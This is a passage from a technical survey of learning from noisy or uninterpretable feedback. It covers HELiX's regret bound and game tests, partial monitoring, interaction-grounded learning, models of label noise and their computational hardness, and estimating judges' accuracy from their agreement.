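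A learner that always acted on the best-fitting hypothesis could get stuck. If the best story under that hypothesis was in fact mediocre, and the notes on the story fitted the hypothesis well, the learner might never try anything better. Xu and colleagues liken this greedy approach to showing a language model the history of feedback and asking for its next action. They conjecture that the greedy approach has no regret guarantee in general.

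### The regret bound

Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of HELiX over T rounds grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is the number of hypotheses or, for an infinite list, the number of groups of nearly equivalent ones. The theorem requires unbiased feedback. It doesn't require discriminative feedback, but it is informative only if d is finite.

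The proof begins with optimism, meaning that HELiX chooses the story with the highest value predicted by any remaining hypothesis. Suppose that prediction is 0.9. The true hypothesis is among those remaining, so the best story can't be worth more than 0.9. If the chosen story is worth 0.5, the regret in that round is at most 0.4, the amount by which the hypothesis overestimated it. Total regret is at most the sum of these overestimates.

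The next step limits how often a large error can occur. When an action depends on a group of earlier actions, a hypothesis can be wrong about that action by more than ε only if its excess loss on the group is more than ε². If the action depends on K separate groups, a hypothesis with such an error has a total excess loss of more than Kε². But the excess loss of a hypothesis still on the list is at most about three times the tolerance β, so K is at most about 3β/ε².

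In a long run of rounds with large errors, some action must be dependent on many groups, because no sequence of independent actions is longer than d. Combining the two limits shows that errors larger than ε occur in at most (3β/ε² + 1) × d rounds. Adding up errors of all sizes gives a regret of about

2 × √(3 × d × β × T).

For a general loss, β grows roughly as √T, and substituting this gives the T^(3/4) rate.

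Average regret per round then shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The constants are also large. With 100 hypotheses and a dimension of 5, the bound stays above the worst possible regret, a loss of 1 in every round, until about round 315,000. A learner that knew the critiques were accurate could solve the five-step problem with corrections in six attempts. The theorem shows that HELiX eventually learns from noisy critiques and how the difficulty grows, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many critiques a learner needs.

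With a squared loss the rate improves to √T, so halving the average regret takes only four times as many rounds. The rate improves because a smaller tolerance is enough. If a rival's prediction differs from the truth by D, the truth gains D² on it per round on average, and the random part of the gain is proportional to D. When D is small, luck therefore helps the rival only a little, and when D is large, the rival falls behind too quickly for luck to matter. Russo and Van Roy prove that, with high probability, the truth's total squared error never exceeds a given rival's by more than an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For scores between 0 and 1, 100 hypotheses and a 5% risk, that amount is about 7.6, compared with a general tolerance of 738 after 10,000 rounds.

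### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested the practical version of HELiX on two games, both with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Battleship, the model had 20 turns on each of 20 maps to sink three ships, which were five, four and three cells long. After each shot, it learned whether it had hit a ship, which type it was, and where its earlier shots had landed. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover every safe square without hitting a mine, and each uncovered square showed how many mines were next to it. The researchers scored both games with rewards the model never saw, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it and 0.2 for choosing a safe square.

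On each turn of HELiX, the model proposes three hypotheses, each with its best action, and scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action has the top score under all three, there is consensus and the program takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest single score under any hypothesis. The researchers mainly compared HELiX with ordinary step-by-step prompting, in which the model states one hypothesis and acts on it. They also tested HELiX without the consensus check.

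HELiX earned more reward than either alternative in both games, and much more than ordinary prompting in Minesweeper. Another variant, which broke ties by comparing each action with random ones, did better still. The paper plots cumulative reward but doesn't include a table of final scores.

HELiX also used about 2.8 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in Battleship, 4.0 times as many as the 0.7 million for ordinary prompting. In Minesweeper the ratio was 3.7. Without the consensus check, HELiX used even more tokens, 4.5 and 4.6 times as many as ordinary prompting, but earned lower rewards, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of the check. It could still explain part of HELiX's advantage over ordinary prompting, because no comparison gave ordinary prompting the same number of tokens, for example by letting it make several attempts and take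 a vote.

### Easy problems with a large dimension

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees that HELiX can learn, but learning can also be easy when the dimension is large. Suppose the editor answers every submission with "send me the ghost story about the lighthouse", and this is always the best story. The writer can send it at once and has no further regret. But the answer doesn't reveal the rewards of the other stories, so hypotheses that differ only in those rewards always fit the feedback equally well, and the dimension is infinite.

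HELiX handles this case with the consensus check. If the writer knows that the recommendation is always right, the tolerance can be zero, and after one note the same story is best under every remaining hypothesis. Without the check, an optimistic learner could keep trying other stories that score highly under some hypothesis. In the five-step mathematics problem, by contrast, the best action also determines the whole reward, because every other solution earns 0, so feedback that gives the full solution has a dimension of 1.

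The ordinary eluder dimension can be misleading too. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its eluder dimension is exponentially large, but a different algorithm does better than the dimension suggests. Xu and colleagues leave open how to find a measure that also gives a lower limit on regret, and suggest basing it on how much the feedback reveals about the best action.

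### Partial monitoring

Researchers have found exact limits for a narrower class of problems, called *partial monitoring*. The learner chooses an action, the environment chooses an outcome, and the learner sees a signal but not its loss, which is a number measuring how bad the action was given that outcome. The learner has two tables in advance, which give the loss and the signal for every combination of action and outcome. It therefore knows which outcomes could produce each signal, but not which outcomes will occur.

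*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a simplified spam filter. The filter can label an email "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, but it is never told whether the label was right. It can also answer "don't know", with a fixed loss of c, and is then told whether the email was spam. The value of c determines how quickly the best possible algorithm can learn in the worst case.

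| Loss for "don't know" | Type of problem | Worst-case regret over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One action is always best | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1/2 | Locally observable | about √T |
| Above 1/2 | Globally but not locally observable | about T^(2/3) |
| Option not available | Not globally observable | proportional to T |

A problem is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that might be best by combining signals from all its actions. In symbols, for each such pair a and b there must be a function v of the action and its signal such that, for every outcome i,

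Σ_c v(c, signal of action c under outcome i) = loss(a, i) − loss(b, i).

For the spam filter, the loss from answering "spam" is 1 lower than the loss from answering "not spam" if the email is spam, and 1 higher if it isn't. The filter can therefore estimate the difference in loss from its "don't know" answers by counting −1 for each spam email and +1 for each other email.

Two actions are neighbours if the best choice switches from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. *Local observability* also requires that the learner can compare neighbours using only signals from those two actions and from any others that are equally good at the switching point. If c is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best answer when spam and other emails are about equally common, so the filter gets its information from an action that is sometimes the best choice anyway.

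If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best answer, so every use of it adds to the regret. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) attributes the slower rate to this loss from gathering information. A learner that gathers information for m rounds loses an amount proportional to m. Its remaining estimation error adds a loss of about 1/√m per round, or T/√m over T rounds. The two losses balance when m is about T^(2/3), so the regret is also of that order.

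*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) shows that setting a price has the same difficulty. Each buyer has a secret maximum price, and the seller learns only whether the buyer accepts. To compare prices of 1 and 3, the seller needs to know how many buyers would pay 2 but no more, and has to try a price of 2 to find out. The problem is therefore globally but not locally observable.

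Small gaps in the signals can make a problem hopeless. In another of their examples, one action has losses of 1 to 6 across six outcomes, and the other has the same losses in reverse. The signals identify the first four outcomes but don't distinguish the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45% of rounds and the ambiguous signal appears in the rest. If that signal always means the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.6 per round. If it always means the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. The learner sees the same signals in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which action is better.

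Bartók and colleagues proved that every finite problem falls into one of the four types when outcomes are random. They also classified most problems in which an adversary chooses the outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári classified the rest. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) applied the observability conditions to problems in which the learner sees some context, such as the text of an email, before it acts.

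The conditions concern differences in loss between actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some easy problems, the learner can estimate every difference it needs but not the loss of each action. Likewise, the writer in the lighthouse story could find the best action without learning the reward. The classification also gives lower bounds on regret, which the transfer eluder dimension doesn't, but only because the learner knows the tables, and nobody has such a table for an editor's notes.

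### Signals of unknown meaning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite assumption about the signals. The learner doesn't know at first what any signal means, like a smart speaker that has to work out how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a spoken request, takes an action and receives a signal, but it never sees the reward, which is 0 or 1.

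The learner has to find both a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a *decoder* that turns signals into guesses about the reward. Xie and colleagues assume that, once the reward is fixed, the signal doesn't depend on the context or the action. For example, the owner's annoyed tone must be the same whether the speaker played the wrong song or set the wrong alarm.

Simply looking for the policy with the highest decoded reward doesn't work, because a decoder that reads every signal as good would make every policy look perfect. The learner instead maximises the advantage over a policy that it knows to be bad, such as acting at random. Under the independence assumption, the decoded advantage equals

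(V(π) − V(bad)) × (E[ψ | r = 1] − E[ψ | r = 0]),

where V is the true average reward of a policy, π is the policy under consideration and ψ is the decoder's guess. The second factor measures how much higher the decoder rates good results than bad ones. If the decoder gives only pass or fail verdicts, this is its Youden's index, J.

The learner can also score well by pairing a terrible policy with a decoder that swaps good and bad, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The comparison with the bad policy rules this out. Suppose the task is to name a handwritten digit, and random guesses are right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a fully inverted decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With only two possible answers, random guesses would be right half the time, both solutions would score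 0.5, and the learner couldn't choose between them.

With little data, the inverted solution can also look better than the correct one by chance, so the algorithm explores at random before relying on what it has learned. Its regret then grows as T^(2/3).

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. When the learner named a digit correctly, it received a picture of a handwritten 1 as feedback, and when it was wrong, it received a picture of a 0. Nobody told the learner which picture meant a correct answer. After 60,000 examples, it named 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the true reward and 90.6% for one that saw the correct labels.

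Sorting the pictures into two groups would also have worked in that experiment, but it doesn't work in general. For example, the task could have ten versions, one for each digit. In the version for 7, a correct answer produces a picture of a 7, and a wrong answer produces a picture of one of the other nine digits with equal probability. If the learner guesses at random, each digit appears in 10% of the pictures in every version, so the learner can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means success. It has to look at which combinations of context and action produce each digit.

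The independence assumption is often unrealistic. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran et al., 2022) describes a computer that guesses the number a person is thinking of, displays its guess and reads the person's brain activity. The scan reflects both the displayed number, which is the action, and the person's reaction to it. The paper therefore lets the signal depend on the action as well as the reward, but not on the context. Some assumption is still necessary, because a signal that merely repeated the context and the action would add no information about the reward.

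The method learns a separate decoder for each action, and each decoder could be inverted, because every environment has a mirror image, with good and bad swapped, that produces exactly the same signals. To tell the two apart, the learner needs, for each action, a baseline policy whose success rate with that action is clearly above or clearly below one half, and it must know which. In the number-guessing task, it is enough to know that always displaying the same number would usually be wrong.

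Even the weaker assumption excludes most critiques in words, because a critique such as "Your third step should be a subtraction" depends on the problem as well as on the attempt and whether it was correct. Interaction-grounded learning also uses signals only to recover the reward, so it would gain nothing from the correction itself, which reduced the dimension from 100,000 to 5 in the mathematics example. However, the learner does not need to be able to check a hypothesis against a critique, and it can start without understanding any of the signals.

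## How much random error in labels can a learner tolerate?

If errors are purely random, a learner can tolerate any error rate below one half, although the number of labels it needs grows steeply near that limit. It can tolerate only a much lower rate if somebody chooses which labels are wrong.

Learning theorists usually study this question in a setting where the learner can't choose its actions. Suppose the writer stops submitting stories and instead buys a random sample of old submissions from the magazine's archive, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Each mark is a *label*. A hypothesis is now a rule that sorts stories into good and bad, and its *true error* is the share of stories it would sort wrongly by the magazine's real standards. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) goal is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε.

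If the labels are accurate, the writer can discard every rule that contradicts one and keep any of the others. Servedio gives a number of labels that is always enough,

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of rules. With 100 rules, a true error of at most 10% and a 5% risk of failure, that is 77 labels.

### Random classification noise

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the simplest model of faulty labels in 1988, in which each label flips with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the story being labeled. The false-positive and false-negative rates both equal η, so Youden's index J is 1 − 2η.

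The writer can no longer expect any rule to fit every label, but can still look for the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this works. A rule with true error e disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − e). Adding the two gives

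disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × e.

The true rule disagrees only with the incorrect labels, which are a share η of the total. When η is below 1/2, every other rule disagrees with more labels, and the rules rank in the same order as they would with accurate labels. The most accurate rule on the list therefore ranks first even if the true rule is missing. At η = 1/2, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the learner cannot tell which is better. Above 1/2, the order reverses and the most accurate rule ranks last.

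Noise also narrows the gap between how often the true rule and a rival disagree with the labels. At a noise rate of η = 0.1, a rival with a true error of 10% disagrees with 18% of labels, while the true rule disagrees with 10%, a gap of 8 percentage points. At η = 0.4, the rival disagrees with 42% and the true rule with 40%, a gap of 2 points.

To be safe, the writer needs to estimate every rule's disagreement to within half the gap. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the rules at once gives the standard bound on the number of labels,

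2 × ln(2|H| / δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²).

For the same 100 rules, this is about 2,600 labels at η = 0.1 and 41,500 at η = 0.4, which is 16 times as many because the gap is a quarter as wide. The jump from 77 labels is partly due to the method of proof, since Laird found a better bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The formula requires an upper limit on η, which the writer may not know. If the true rule is on the list, the writer can find a limit from the labels, because the true rule is expected to disagree with a fraction η of them. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries the limits 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. In each round it takes a new, larger sample and stops if some rule disagrees with a fraction of the labels clearly below the current limit. With 100 rules and a 5% risk, the first three rounds take 288, 1,240 and 5,312 labels.

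### Unequal error rates

Most judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Learning is still possible if the two error rates add up to less than 1, so that J is positive, even if one of them is above 1/2.

Suppose a strict judge passes 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the same answer fails even more correct answers, even if the judge's errors are independent. A correct answer passes a single check 40% of the time, but it passes a majority of 20 checks only 13% of the time and a majority of 100 checks about 2% of the time. With enough checks, the majority vote fails nearly every answer, whether correct or wrong.

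The verdicts can still be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but a 50% threshold is too high. Any threshold between 10% and 40% works with enough checks. With 20 checks, passing an answer when at least 25% of its checks pass it fails about 5% of correct answers and passes about 4% of wrong ones. Both error rates shrink as the number of checks increases.

A learner that chooses whichever rule disagrees with the fewest labels can choose a false one. Suppose half the answers are correct, and a judge rejects 60% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The true rule then disagrees with 35% of the judge's verdicts, while a rule that calls every answer wrong disagrees with only 25%.

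Comparing pass rates solves this problem too, without knowing the error rates. Each rule divides the answers into those it calls correct and those it calls wrong. Suppose a share p of the first group and a share q of the second really are correct. By the formula for the expected verdict, the groups pass at rates of FPR + J × p and FPR + J × q, so the difference between them is

J × (p − q).

The difference in pass rates between the two groups is largest when p is 1 and q is 0, which is true only of the correct rule. With the strict judge, the correct rule has a difference of 0.3 and every other rule has less. The rule that calls everything wrong puts all the answers in one group, so there is no second pass rate to compare. A learner has to be careful with rules that put very few answers in one group, because that group's pass rate is unreliable.

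The comparison relies on the errors being random rather than systematic. It doesn't give the error rates, but these can be estimated from trusted labels or, in some cases, from the agreement among several judges.

### Errors that depend on the example

Some cases are harder to label than others. The table lists four models of noise, from mildest to most severe, and what a learner can achieve under each with unlimited labels and computing time.

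| Noise | What can go wrong | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label flips with the same probability η, below 1/2 | The true rule |
| Massart | Each example has its own flip probability, at most η, below 1/2 | The true rule |
| Agnostic | An adversary chooses which labels to flip, up to a share ν of them | A true error of at most 2ν |
| Malicious | With probability η, an adversary replaces both the example and its label | No true error below η / (1 − η) in the worst case |

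Under *Massart noise*, some examples can be mislabeled more often than others. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of handwriting, where people are more likely to misread a cursive "e" as an "a" than to misread a printed capital. The learner knows that no label is wrong more often than right, but doesn't know which examples are hard.

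When every flip probability is below 1/2, the true rule has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. On an example with flip probability η(x), the true rule disagrees with the label with probability η(x), and a rule that gets the example wrong disagrees with probability 1 − η(x). The difference, 1 − 2η(x), is positive because η(x) < 1/2.

Label errors can, however, change the order in which false rules rank. Suppose one false rule is wrong about 10% of stories, and those stories are all labeled accurately. Another is wrong about 20%, and the labels on those stories flip 40% of the time. The first rule disagrees with 10 percentage points more labels than the true rule does. The second disagrees with only 4 points more (20 × (0.6 − 0.4)), so it looks better even though its true error is twice as large.

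In a closely related model, *malicious classification noise*, an adversary controls each label with probability η and can flip it or leave it alone. Robert Sloan proved that the standard bound for random noise is still enough. The adversary's choices are equivalent to flipping every label it controls, which gives ordinary random noise, and then changing some of them back. Each label changed back removes one disagreement from the true rule's total and at most one from a rival's, so the true rule's total never rises relative to a rival's.

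*Agnostic noise* is more damaging because the adversary chooses which labels to flip. Suppose two rules differ on 20% of stories and the adversary can flip 10% of all labels. If it flips half the labels on the stories where the rules differ, each rule disagrees with 10% of all labels, and the archive looks the same whichever rule is true. The writer can still pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. That rule disagrees with at most 10% of labels, and at most 10% of labels are wrong, so its true error is at most 20%.

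Diochnos gives an example in which an adversary comes close to this limit. Suppose the magazine's verdict depends only on how many of a long list of criteria a story meets. The writer groups the stories by that number and takes the majority label in each group to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. An adversary can pick groups that contain just over 10% of the stories and flip slightly more than half of their labels. The adversary then changes little more than 5% of all labels but forces a true error of at least 10%. With enough stories in each group, the same method would tolerate random noise of 40%, because correct labels would still be the majority in every group.

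In the *malicious noise* model, which Leslie Valiant proposed, the adversary can also invent examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε if the noise rate is ε / (1 + ε) or more. Guaranteeing an error below 10%, for example, requires a noise rate below 1 in 11.

Suppose 10% of submissions are ghost stories and two rules differ only on those. Of every 11 records in the archive, an average of 10 are genuine, including one correctly labeled ghost story and nine other stories. The adversary makes the eleventh a mislabeled ghost story. Ghost stories then appear as "accepted" and "rejected" equally often, whichever rule is true, and a larger archive would have the same proportions. If the adversary could change only labels, it would control one in 11 of the labels on ghost stories, and the correct labels would easily outnumber the wrong ones.

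### When there are enough labels but too many rules

The standard bound on the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a few thousand labels can be enough to choose among more rules than any computer could check. The bound does not include the time needed to find the best rule.

Suppose the magazine accepts a story only if it meets every criterion on a secret list. If the list is drawn from 100 possible criteria, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the list that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

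The writer can avoid the search by examining one criterion at a time, as in a method that Diochnos outlines. If a criterion is on the secret list, every story that fails it is bad, so the magazine accepts these stories only by mistake, at a rate of η. If the criterion isn't on the list, some of the stories that fail it may be good. With η = 0.1 and a quarter of those stories good, the magazine accepts 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 30%, of them. The writer starts with all 100 criteria and drops each one for which the acceptance rate among failing stories is clearly above 10%. An irrelevant criterion can remain if very few good stories fail it, but then it causes very few errors.

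This method uses only averages. Kearns made this the basis of the *statistical query* model, in which the learner asks for averages over all the examples and gets answers accurate to within a tolerance τ. About 1/τ² labels are enough to answer one query. Kearns proved that any class of rules learnable this way from accurate labels is also learnable with random noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that random noise is predictable, so the learner can cancel its effect on any average. For example, the acceptance rate of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 25%, the true share of good stories. Under Massart noise, the flip probability varies in unknown ways, so this correction isn't available.

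Almost all known learning algorithms can work with statistical queries. The main exception is the standard algorithm for *parity* rules. Suppose, implausibly, that the magazine accepts a story if it meets an odd number of the criteria on its secret list. With accurate labels, each story gives an equation about the list, and the writer can solve the equations by adding them to eliminate the unknowns one by one. With noisy labels, the errors accumulate in the sums. At η = 0.1, the sum of 20 equations is correct only 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Averages don't help either, because if stories meet each criterion at random half the time and the list has at least two criteria, the magazine accepts half the stories that meet any given criterion and half of those that don't.

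The labels still identify the true list. By the standard bound, about 23,000 labels are enough at η = 0.1 to rule out every list with a true error of 10% or more, and when the stories are random, every wrong list has a true error of 50%. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the true list, and cryptographers have built several systems on the assumption that no efficient way exists.

Diochnos's survey, dated November 18, 2026, still describes efficient learning of parities with random noise as a central open problem, although open problems in mathematics have recently been closing quickly. On October 6, OpenAI released AI-generated results on hundreds of them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at 372.

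### Weighted rubrics with a pass mark

A *halfspace* is a rule that accepts an example if a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold, like a weighted rubric with a pass mark. Algorithms can learn halfspaces efficiently from accurate labels or labels with random noise. With agnostic noise, there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can, in general, do appreciably better than guessing, even if the best halfspace fits nearly all the labels.

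Massart noise lies between the two, and its difficulty remained unclear for three decades. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, trace the question to Sloan in 1988. Until recently, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when every flip probability was at most 1%. The difficulty was computational, since the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

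In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found an efficient algorithm that learns a rule whose rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is at most slightly above η, the highest flip probability of any example. This guarantee is weak when only a few examples have high flip probabilities. Suppose labels flip 30% of the time on 1% of stories and are accurate on the rest. The true rule disagrees with only 0.3% of labels, but the learned rule is guaranteed to disagree with at most about 30%.

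Later results suggest that this is close to the best an efficient algorithm can do. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below η, even if almost all labels are accurate. Their proof needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that no efficient algorithm of any kind can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, which is a slightly weaker limit. They assume the hardness of Learning with Errors, a cryptographic problem that involves detecting a hidden pattern in equations with small random errors.

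Both results are for the worst possible mix of examples. If the features instead follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, efficient algorithms can come close to the error of the true rule.

Learning also takes fewer labels if no example is too close to the pass mark. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis et al., 2025) assumes that every example is at least a distance γ, the *margin*, from the true threshold. Its algorithm, Perspectron, reaches an error rate within ε of η with about 1/(γ²ε²) labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This matches the best known efficient algorithms for random noise. The best earlier algorithm for Massart noise that also produced a halfspace needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). If γ and ε are both 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 labels for Perspectron and 10 million for the earlier algorithm.

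Perspectron reads one example at a time and moves its weights toward the label. The step is proportional to η if the current weights predicted the label and to 1 − η if they didn't. With η = 0.1, the step is nine times as large when the prediction disagrees with the label. Suppose the weights already classify a story correctly and its label flips 10% of the time. There are then nine small steps toward the truth for each large step away from it, so they cancel on average. If the label flips less often, the average step is toward the truth. If the weights classify the story wrongly, the steps toward the truth are both larger and more frequent. Perspectron also takes larger steps for examples near its current threshold, up to a limit set by the margin so that no single example has too much influence.

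### When asking again doesn't help

Label noise is *fresh* if a judge's errors are independent each time they see the same example, and *persistent* if the judge repeats the same error every time. If an editor misjudges a story 20% of the time and decides afresh on each reading, the majority verdict is wrong 5.8% of the time after five readings and 0.4% after 15. If the editor instead repeats the first verdict on every reading, the majority verdict is still wrong 20% of the time, however many readings there are.

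The distinction doesn't matter for a writer with a large archive of different stories. Each story has one label, and if the persistent errors are scattered at random, the disagreement formula and the standard bound still hold. The writer can recover the true rule from the other stories and use it to correct a wrong label.

When noise is persistent, a limited supply of stories limits how certain a learner can be. Suppose two rules disagree about only five of the available stories. With a 20% error rate, the false rule fits those five labels better than the true rule 5.8% of the time, however often the writer asks about them. If the rules disagree about 25 stories, this falls to 0.04%. Only different stories that separate the rules add evidence, so a learner that keeps running totals should count a repeated verdict only once.

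Choosing new examples can make up for persistent noise, and it makes the parity problem easy. To find out whether a criterion is on the magazine's secret list, the writer makes up a random story and a second version that differs only in that criterion. If the verdicts are accurate, they differ exactly when the criterion is on the list. If each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the comparison is right 82% of the time, because it is right when both verdicts are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 different pairs per criterion are enough to be 95% sure of the whole list. For 100 criteria, that takes 7,600 verdicts and very little computation. The pairs need to be different because, under persistent noise, asking about the same pair again would return the same verdicts.

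### A finite number of wrong examples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a model of learning without probabilities. A language in this model is any set of strings, and the learner sees an endless stream of examples in which every string of an unknown language eventually appears. The learner *identifies* the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) contrasts this with *generation* in the limit, where the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. Generation is possible for any collection of infinite languages that can be put in a numbered list, while identification is impossible for many collections of languages, even fairly simple ones.

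A few wrong examples can prevent identification even when there are only two candidates. Suppose one language contains only the even numbers, all of them, and the other also contains 1, 3 and 5. If the stream may include up to three errors, a stream of even numbers with 1, 3 and 5 among them could come from either language, and no later example can show which. In the PAC model, three errors in an endless sample would have no lasting effect, because their share would shrink to zero. In this setting, a number may appear only once whichever language is the true one, so the learner has no frequencies to compare. The learner can still generate valid new examples, because every even number belongs to both languages.

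Butoi and Cotterell calculate how many more examples a learner needs for generation when some are wrong. For a finite collection of languages, k wrong examples raise the upper bound by k times the number of languages, so three errors and ten languages add 30 examples. In that case, a language remains a candidate as long as it lacks at most three of the strings seen so far. Ten candidates can therefore lack at most 30 of these strings between them, and the rest belong to every candidate. Once there are enough of these shared strings, the candidates must have infinitely many in common, and the learner can generate from those without knowing the true language.

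## Can several judges reveal the truth when no correct answers are known?

Several judges can reveal how accurate each of them is, and which answers are probably correct, if they make their mistakes independently and do better than chance. One judge can't, because its pass rate depends on its false-positive rate, its false-negative rate and the share of correct answers, all of which are unknown. Suppose a judge passes 50% of a batch of answers. Half the answers could be correct and the judge perfect. Or only a quarter could be correct, with the judge passing all of those and a third of the wrong ones (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5). A larger batch would give a more precise pass rate but wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

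A second judge who grades the same answers adds two facts (its own pass rate and how often both judges pass an answer) and two unknown error rates, so the investigator now has three facts and five unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes. Because the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, they provide seven independent facts, which equals the number of unknowns. Walter (1984) reached the same conclusion in medicine, where error rates can be estimated from three independent observers but not from two. Walter's example was a series of patients whom three radiologists had assessed separately.

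### Accuracy from agreement

The calculation is simplest when each judge is equally likely to err on correct and wrong answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use it in *Fast and Three-rious* to combine cheap sources of labels, such as crowd workers and rules of thumb, into training data. They write each verdict as +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and write the unknown truth the same way. Let *a* be the average product of a judge's verdict and the truth. The product is 1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a judge with 90% accuracy has *a* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the two error rates are equal, *a* is also the judge's Youden's index.

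Nobody can compute *a* directly without the truth. But in the product of two judges' verdicts the truth cancels out, since its square is always 1. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the average product is

average of (verdict 1 × verdict 2) = a₁ × a₂,

and the left side needs only the verdicts. For judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of *a* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the investigator would see the following.

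| Judges | Same verdict | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge's value:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8.

The accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges.

The square root could also be −0.8. In that case the other values are −0.6 and −0.4, and the judges have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three judges who are usually wrong agree with each other exactly as often as three who are usually right, so the verdicts can't distinguish the two cases. *Embroid* (2023) resolves this by assuming that every judge is better than random. Fu and colleagues assume only that the judges are better than random on average. A single judge who is usually wrong would be detectable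 among good ones, because its products with the others would be negative.

The method also works when the two error rates differ, but it needs one more fact. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let θ be the share of correct answers. The covariance between two judges' verdicts is then J₁ × J₂ × θ(1 − θ), which again follows from independence. The three covariances give each J only up to the unknown factor θ(1 − θ). The missing fact is the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own pass rates, which equals

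J₁ × J₂ × J₃ × θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ).

Dividing this by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the J's and leaves an expression in θ alone. Once θ and the J's are known, each judge's error rates can be calculated from its pass rate.

### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for any number of judges. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records, which contain mistakes, even when the patient's true response was unavailable. Their model gives each judge a table of error rates, with one row for each true category, and assumes that the judges err independently given the true category.

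The algorithm alternates between two steps. It usually starts from the majority verdicts.

1. Given the current error rates, it calculates the probability that each answer is correct.
2. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates every judge's error rates and the share of correct answers.

Each round updates the estimates so that the observed verdicts are at least as probable under them as before, and the algorithm stops when the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way to reach the best-fitting estimates, but it can stop at estimates that fit better than any similar ones without being the best overall.

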